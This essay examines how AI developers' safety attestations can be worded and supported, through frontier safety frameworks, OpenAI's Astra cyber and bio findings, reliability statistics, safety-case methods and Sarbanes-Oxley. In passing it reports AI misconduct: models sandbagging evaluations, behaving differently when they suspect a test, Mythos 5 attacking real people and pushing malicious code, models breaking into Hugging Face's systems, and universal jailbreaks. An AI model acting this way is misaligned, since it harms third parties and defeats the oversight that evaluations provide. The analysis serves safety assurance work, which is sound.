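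Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Under the current version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms together, so a year at double speed brings two such gains, which multiply to about 81-fold.

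Anthropic revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster but other obstacles slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change may be sensible, but a signed statement that a model is "below the automated research threshold" now means little unless it names the version of the policy.

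### Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI's determination for Astra is the best documented example of a company moving from an uncertain finding to a definite one. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

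OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion. The announcement cited internal tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments, but gave no results. It stated the finding as "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI nonetheless tightened its security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began to monitor every use in which the model could act through software tools.

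These precautions took substantial time and computing power. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra projects and the company's largest planned training run of its kind were still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Some of these measures responded to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. By then, OpenAI was writing that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

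On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". There were three kinds of new evidence.

The first was a set of standard tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

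OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real software and were not allowed to give it ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

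The third kind of evidence came from Irregular, an outside security company, and was more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results make it very likely that Astra is a dangerous hacking tool in the wrong hands. It is less clear that Astra meets the first definition, because OpenAI describes two successes against hardened targets and the definition requires "many". The second definition doesn't require "many" and arguably fits the evidence better, yet OpenAI's public explanation closely follows the first. The phrase "we believe" signals a judgement, but readers have to work out which part of it is weakest. The doubt did little harm here, because wrongly deciding that Astra had crossed the threshold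 would lead to unnecessary safeguards.

OpenAI based the release on a second judgement, stating that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported, among other figures, that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test built from tricks for getting round its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI gave no figure for the overall chance that an attacker gets through, or for the highest chance it would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 framework, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

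### Astra's biological abilities

OpenAI never reached a definite finding in biology, and the system card concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". OpenAI ran four tests of whether a model can solve the practical problems that tend to stop novices in a laboratory. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated each score as if every refusal had been a correct answer.

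| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above the threshold. In the third test, however, the result depends entirely on how OpenAI treats refusals. Without refusals, Astra would score between 63.3% and 90%, and the threshold is 80%. The adjusted score is an upper bound, so a low score would be good evidence for ruling the capability out, but a high score shows only that the capability remains possible.

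OpenAI also thinks the third and fourth tests may be saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between models. It is considering retiring both. All four tests consist of written questions, while the threshold concerns whether a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and notes that experiments with people in real laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion".

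The negative finding at the next level up deserves more scrutiny, because an error there would leave safeguards too weak. OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology because it scored below the cut-off on all four tests of biological design. Astra came closest on predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost exactly the same on that test. Astra fell well short on the other three.

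Three of these tests were new, and for each of them OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult". It chose preliminary cut-offs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case it also used a statistical baseline as a guide. A yes-or-no finding about the most dangerous biological abilities therefore rests partly on the judgment of these experts and OpenAI's staff. This may have been the best available method, but a reader would still want to know how far the experts disagreed, because a cut-off they all roughly agreed on is much better evidence than the average of 14 widely differing guesses.

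The four tests also don't fully cover the definition of Critical. A model can be Critical if it helps an expert design a new threat, and failing design tests is reasonable evidence against that. It can also be Critical if it can produce a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help. This doesn't require designing anything new, so the tests provide little evidence about it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found more progress than OpenAI's design tests showed. It tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, this version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the limits of the task. These results do not show that Astra is Critical, but they make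 it harder to judge its capability by four low scores alone.

OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or more time might reveal more. A model may also withhold abilities when it detects signs that it is being tested. A low score therefore cannot quite show that a model lacks an ability, though a high score can show that it has one. The wording "We are treating Astra as High" avoids this problem because "treating" describes OpenAI's decision, so the statement is true whatever the model can do.

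Negative findings can also go out of date quickly. On 3 September OpenAI reported that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with a High rating in that category, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### What "cannot rule out" tells a reader

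"Cannot rule out" works well as a trigger for safeguards. If treating a dangerous model as safe is 99 times as bad as treating a safe model as dangerous, a company should take precautions at any probability of danger above 1%, whether it is 2% or 90%. Waiting for a precise estimate could also be dangerous. OpenAI restricted Astra more than three weeks before it was ready to say that the model was Critical, and the restrictions turned out to be warranted.

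The phrase "we cannot rule it out" gives little information about how likely a model is to be dangerous. A chief safety officer could truthfully sign it whether their team was 90% confident that the model was harmless or 90% confident that it was dangerous. If a company honestly applied the phrase to a hundred models, about one would prove dangerous if each had a 1% chance of being so, and about ninety would if each had a 90% chance.

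Other people have to use a laboratory's finding to make decisions with different stakes, and they can't do so if the finding could mean either a 1% or a 90% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A hospital deciding whether to bring forward a costly software update might reasonably ignore a 1% chance that a new model can break into its systems, but not a 90% chance. A government deciding whether to warn every power company in the country is in a similar position.

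The phrase also mixes up what is known about the model with how hard the company looked. A developer may be unable to rule out much because it ran only two quick tests, or because it ran fifty and got alarming results. Since almost nothing could prove the statement false, it adds nothing to a signer's record of calibration. A company that applied it to every new model would be like a forecaster who says 50% every day. OpenAI came close to this in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). This is prudent, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a worrying model from an ordinary one.

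### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold protects people only if the framework is clear about what the developer must do next. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that the High rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or escaping control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It also alleged a breach of SB 53, which binds large developers to their own frameworks.

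OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Critics answered that a company should not be allowed to claim an exception to its own rules after the release.

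The critics have the better argument on attestations. OpenAI's staff may well have always intended the company's reading, and a rule that considers autonomy makes sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm by itself. But a reader of the published framework could not have known about the condition. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after the fact, outsiders can no longer check its claim that it followed its framework. Deciding that the model lacked autonomy was also a second capability finding, and it too rested on proxies and expert judgement.

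OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra. Astra's system card states that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of both the model's hacking ability and its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI has also promised to revise the framework.

### Outside ratings and the companies' replies

In the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, outside reviewers graded the best safety frameworks B- (Anthropic), C+ (OpenAI) and C (Google DeepMind). The reviewers wanted thresholds that outsiders could measure. They also criticised all three companies and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

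*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues concluded that it was hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores measure what the 2025 documents promised, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and the frameworks have changed since.

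Quantitative benchmarks are not enough on their own. METR notes that the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, puts unusual emphasis on them. The *AI Safety Index* still gave that framework a D, because it had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

Anthropic used to specify its tests for capability thresholds in advance. It stopped in 2024, arguing in its policy documents that fixed tests may miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests change too often to be specified ahead of time. It now writes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's experience supports this. In a single system card, it replaced two biological design tests with three others. It dropped one of the old tests partly because some versions of the model had inferred a hint about the answers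 from the name of a setting in the test software.

The reply is convincing about tests but not about how much risk a company will accept. A developer can set a limit, such as a one in ten thousand chance per year of some defined disaster, before it knows which tests it will use to estimate that chance. It could then change the tests as often as necessary while keeping the same limit, and readers could see whether it had changed the limit.

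## How confident the evidence allows a signer to be

A limit on risk is useful only if the developer can show that its system stays within it. Suppose the safety officer's company adds a safeguard meant to block requests for help making a biological weapon. Her new form reads, "The safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests." How confident she can be depends on how many tests her team ran, whether the tests resemble real requests, and what else the argument assumes.

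### How many clean trials the claim needs

The team sends the system n harmful requests, and the safeguard blocks all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the safeguard blocks any one request with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, start from the same formula. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so the team looks for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

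(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for 30,000 clean trials it is 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence in the same bound, the team replaces 0.05 with 0.01, whose logarithm is about −4.6, and needs 46,000 clean trials.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
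|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. The team cannot repair the flaw and then count the other 29,999 trials as evidence of failure-free operation, because the repaired safeguard is a new system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired system seems to be another long run without failures.

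The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials are independent. If the team wrote 300 basic requests and had a program paraphrase each one a hundred times, the paraphrases of each request might all succeed or fail together. The team would then have only 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 100.

It also assumes that the team notices every failure. With 30,000 answers to read, the team will probably use another AI model as the grader. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly used a model to monitor its tests for cheating by other models. It estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by checking it against examples that people had found, and reported its results as lower bounds. If the officer's grader misses one failure in five, her bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000.

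The 95% describes the test procedure. If a developer applied it to many safeguards, it would wrongly pass at most 5% of those with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 or worse. The officer's degree of belief also depends on what she thought before the test. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer to start with a prior belief and update it on the test results using Bayes' theorem. If the officer considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before testing, she would be about 95% sure of the claim after 30,000 clean trials. If every earlier version of the safeguard had failed often, she should be less sure.

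### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose required failure rate can be as low as one in a billion hours, as for some aircraft systems. They argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again before it fails. To expect a billion hours at even odds, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours of operation without failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to expect a million must have more or less believed before testing that the system would run that long.

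Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by starting from a failure rate and calculating how long testing would take. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a team testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard from 2010 also accepts that such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing.

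Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. A chatbot safeguard is more like these systems than like a flight computer, which gives AI developers an advantage. A company can run thousands of copies at once, so it can easily run 30,000 trials. But to bound the failure rate at one in a billion, it would need 3 billion harmful requests that really differ from one another and a grader it could trust on all of them.

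Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because common faults turn up early, leaving the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A good track record justifies less confidence than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight safeguards all met their targets could therefore claim a 90% chance that the ninth will too, provided it is similar to the first eight. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

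### When the tests do not resemble real use

Suppose the officer sees a 10% chance that her team's requests differ from real ones in some way that matters, and thinks that in that case the safeguard would fail on 1 real request in 100. Her confidence in the claim falls to 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%. The expected failure rate changes far more. If she cautiously assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000 when the tests are representative, the average is:

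0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 10.9 in 10,000

That is about eleven times the limit on her form, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the tests were misleading.

| Chance that the tests are unrepresentative | Confidence in the claim | Expected failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 1 |
| 2% | 93% | 3 |
| 10% | 86% | 11 |
| 25% | 71% | 26 |

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. Even after a million clean trials, her confidence could not rise above 90%, and the expected failure rate could not fall below 10 in 10,000. She would gain much more by comparing the test requests with real ones and reducing her doubt about the tests from 10% to 2%. If she cannot estimate how often the system would fail if the tests are misleading, Littlewood and Strigini suggest conservatively assuming that it would always fail. With 10% doubt, her expected failure rate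 would then be about 10%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general version of this argument. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

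One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

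"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking for mistakes separately in the theory, the model and the calculation. Suppose an officer attests that an AI system refuses dangerous requests. Her theory might be that blocking these requests keeps people from getting help, which is wrong if they can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces. Her model of the world is the set of test requests. Her calculation includes the grading program, which might count a blank answer as a refusal when the system had crashed.

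A flawed argument could as easily overstate a risk as understate it when the estimate is middling, but an estimate of one in a billion is already so close to zero that nearly any correction raises it. Doubt about the argument therefore matters most for very strong claims. A one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw would barely affect the officer's earlier finding, in which she had only 90% confidence anyway. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts, which may have to weigh figures such as one physicist's "less than 10⁻⁴⁰". A judge can reasonably treat the probability as much higher than such a figure.

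Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt about the first. This is their answer to another objection, that nothing can be done about the doubt because no argument can rule out its own failure. The officer could get a second argument by hiring an outside team to write its own requests without seeing hers.

### Attackers and hidden abilities

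The officer's 10% may be too low, because people who want to misuse a model search for a request that works rather than sending a random sample. The UK government's announcement of a December 2025 report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

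The zero-failure calculation is nearly irrelevant to universal jailbreaks. If one phrasing in a million defeats the safeguard, 30,000 random requests will probably miss it, but anyone who finds it can post it online for others to copy. The officer could honestly sign a claim about ordinary requests, but a claim about determined attackers requires different evidence, such as how many hours skilled testers took to defeat the safeguard.

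A low score on a capability test may result from weak testing or deliberate underperformance by the model, rather than a lack of ability. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) reports that AISI found models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had not yet seen them try this unprompted.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

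If the officer's model had a similar rate, and it refused more readily whenever it suspected a test, only 4% of her 30,000 trials would resemble real use. Those 1,200 trials would give a bound of 1 in 400. This calculation is pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test without acting differently, and AISI's figure comes from a different kind of test.

Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested shapes its real choices, which is closer to what the officer needs. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated whether the awareness made the model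 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without such an estimate. A developer could get one by running the same requests in versions that look more and less like tests and comparing the failure rates.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied an incident from July 2026, when an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI hacking test it was taking. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

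Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the evaluation. A signer who relies on clean results from such a model should be less confident until the cause is known.

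### Combining the parts of an argument

The officer's claim about one safeguard is usually only part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues studied how doubt adds up across a whole argument, using a method called Assurance 2.0, which the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. The method has three stages:

1. The developer builds a positive case in which each step follows logically from the evidence and from openly stated assumptions.
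2. Critics look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. The developer must answer each one or change the system.
3. The developer assesses whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

Probabilities are assigned only after the argument has passed the logical checks. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a safety case about new kinds of cyberattack. The claim in the fragment is that the developer can detect a new attack and take the model offline within seven days. Those seven days consist of one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

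The fragment has seven parts that could be wrong. Three are the inferences from the evidence to each of these time limits. Three more are assumptions about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The last is that the stages follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave the parts made-up probabilities of between 60% and 90% and combined them in two ways.

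The product method multiplies the probabilities, which gives about 17% for the whole claim. The sum-of-doubts method adds up each part's chance of being wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method gives no confidence at all. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, with the parts equally strong, each part needs about 99.3% under either method:

- **Product:** 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95.
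- **Sum of doubts:** seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%.

A complete safety case is much longer. If it had a hundred parts, each would need about 99.95% confidence. Few judgements in an AI safety case could support that much confidence, least of all a forecast that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

The product method assumes that the parts are independent, but they often aren't. For instance, one underfunded team might run both the monitoring and the shutdown, so that both work or both fail. When parts tend to hold or fail together, the product understates confidence in the whole. The sum-of-doubts limit holds even without independence, because the chance that at least one part is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence too. Seven parts at 99.3% confidence each therefore always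 give at least 95% confidence in the whole, and at most 99.3%, which they reach if they all hold or fail together.

Under both methods, the calculated confidence also falls when a developer writes down an assumption it had previously left unstated, even though the argument is now more transparent. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, which brings back some of the subjectivity the method was supposed to limit.

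A signer can be more confident when two parts of the safety argument separately support the same conclusion. Suppose the company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and also adds a filter, and each misses 1 request in 100. If their failures were independent, only 1 request in 10,000 would get past both. Littlewood and Strigini explain why engineers should not count on independence. In experiments, using several separately written versions of the same software improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a request disguised as a vaccine researcher's question might get past both safeguards. If both miss the same 1 request in 200, the combined failure rate is at least 50 in 10,000, so the company has to test them together.

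### Language models as a panel of experts

A common way to estimate the probabilities for the individual parts is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if their estimates were close together. The final average gave more weight to copies whose estimates stayed steady from round to round.

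The panel first answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, mostly because it gave less extreme probabilities. It also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks may go undisclosed and that commercial pressure may discourage a shutdown. It gave a probability of 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs of the whole process, the answers varied by only a few percentage points.

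They regard this consistency as a major advantage over human panels because an outsider can rerun the process and check the result. But a process can consistently give the same wrong answer. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. The Metaculus questions had known answers, whereas nobody knows whether 67% was right for the shutdown worry. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would still need to test them on safety questions that have since been settled.

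### The case against numbers

Many safety engineers distrust attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. In one study that Barrett and colleagues cite, interviewers asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. A review by Graydon and Holloway found that proposed quantitative methods sometimes gave implausible results, and that their inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases.

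Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is safer than earlier ones because it applies numbers only to arguments that have already passed a logical check, and because its calculations are conservative. But they agree with the critics that the absolute figures for a whole argument carry little significance, which is the point that matters most to a signer. They recommend using the figures mainly for comparisons. In the cyber example, answering the doubt about undetected attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Neither total deserves much trust, but the comparison suggests working on detection first.

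*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more broadly that when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. They want it treated formally instead of left implicit.

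The defence is right that an officer who refuses to give a number still has to decide, and her decision implies one, because approving a model only makes sense above some level of confidence. But multiplying many guesses produces a figure that looks more exact than it is, as the critics correctly point out, so a single figure for the entire safety case would be hard to defend. She could instead give numbers for the few parts where she has real evidence, such as the 30,000 trials, and a rough range for the rest.

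### From a failure rate to a risk

The officer's form gives a failure rate, while most readers want to know how likely it is that people will get hurt. A quantitative risk model connects the two by estimating each step between a request and the harm. If a developer includes a probability of harm in the claim, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, it has to defend the figure with reasons specific to its system.

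In a simple model of the officer's safeguard, ten people a year seriously try to use the AI system to build a weapon, and each sends 500 requests. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats each request as a separate chance to get through.

| Step | If the tests are representative (90% likely) | If they are not (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per request | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
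| Chance that one person gets at least one answer | 5% | 99% |
| Chance that the answer makes an attack succeed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected successful attacks per year, from ten people | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |

Weighting the two columns gives about one successful attack in 700 years. The 10% doubt about the tests almost triples the risk, which would otherwise be one attack in 2,000 years. If each attack killed at least 1,000 people, the risk would be about 14,000 times the limit in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

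The weakest figure in the model is the 1 in 1,000 chance that an answer makes an attack succeed. If the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the result ranges from one attack in 7 years to one in 70,000. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a bare minimum to vary the uncertain inputs and look at the worst case whenever a risk assessment depends on software that nobody can fully test. In this case, the check suggests that the officer's team would learn more about the risk from a month with weapons specialists than from another 30,000 requests.

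## What executives vouch for under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Chief executives of American public companies have faced a version of the officer's problem since 2002. They sign reports that thousands of other people helped to produce, and they cannot check every figure. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. The wording is more modest than swearing that the accounts are right, which is how people often describe the certification, and it is easier to sign honestly.

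### The certification, clause by clause

Section 302 of the Act lists six statements that executives must certify. Several concern internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate, such as requiring two people to approve each large payment.

| Clause | What the officer certifies | Sort of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed the report | Conduct |
| 2 | Based on my knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission | Fact, as far as the signer knows |
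| 3 | Based on my knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects | Judgement, as far as the signer knows |
| 4 | I am responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches me, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days | Mostly conduct |
| 5 | I have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious flaws in the controls, and about any fraud by people who help run them | Conduct |
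| 6 | The report says whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation | Fact |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set fixed wording for these clauses. Its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) bars officers from changing that wording, even in ways that seem trivial. An executive who is 90% sure of the accounts therefore signs the same words as one who is 99% sure. The SEC also interpreted "fairly present" to mean that officers vouch for the accounts' overall accuracy and completeness as well as their compliance with accounting rules, because accounts can follow every rule and still mislead.

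Clause 2 is qualified by the phrase "based on my knowledge", so an executive who has arranged to hear no bad news may sign it truthfully. Clause 4 closes much of that gap, because the same executive would be signing it falsely. The SEC extended the clause 4 duty to non-financial information and recommended that each company set up a committee to decide what is important enough to disclose.

Section 906 requires a second certificate, under criminal law, in which the officers state that the report complies fully with the disclosure rules and fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects. The required statement doesn't include the words "based on my knowledge", but an officer who signs it commits a crime only if they know that the report falls short. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) sets maximum penalties of $1 million and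 ten years in prison for a knowing false certificate, and $5 million and 20 years for a wilful one. Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, reported as a senator that the Justice Department believed it could also prosecute executives who failed to file a certificate.

Section 404 covers only the company's controls over financial reporting. Each year, management must assess whether they are effective and name the framework it used to judge them. Subsection (b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment. Most public companies are now exempt from the auditor requirement, according to *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), congressional testimony by a law professor who wants to narrow subsection (b) further.

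### Where the wording leaves room for doubt

None of these statements includes a degree of confidence, but four phrases in the Act and its rules allow for uncertainty.

| Phrase | What it allows for | A counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Based on my knowledge" | Problems that nobody told the signer about | Test results that never reached the officer |
| "In all material respects" | Errors too small to matter to a reader | A few wrongly graded answers among 30,000 |
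| "Reasonable assurance" | Controls that usually work but sometimes fail | A review process that catches most faulty tests |
| "Reasonable possibility" | A flaw that may never cause an error | Test requests that may not resemble real ones |

The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) defines internal control as a process designed to give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are reliable. A single error in the accounts therefore does not prove that the executive was wrong to call the controls effective. Cunningham likewise points out that a company's accounts can be accurate despite weak controls or false despite strong ones.

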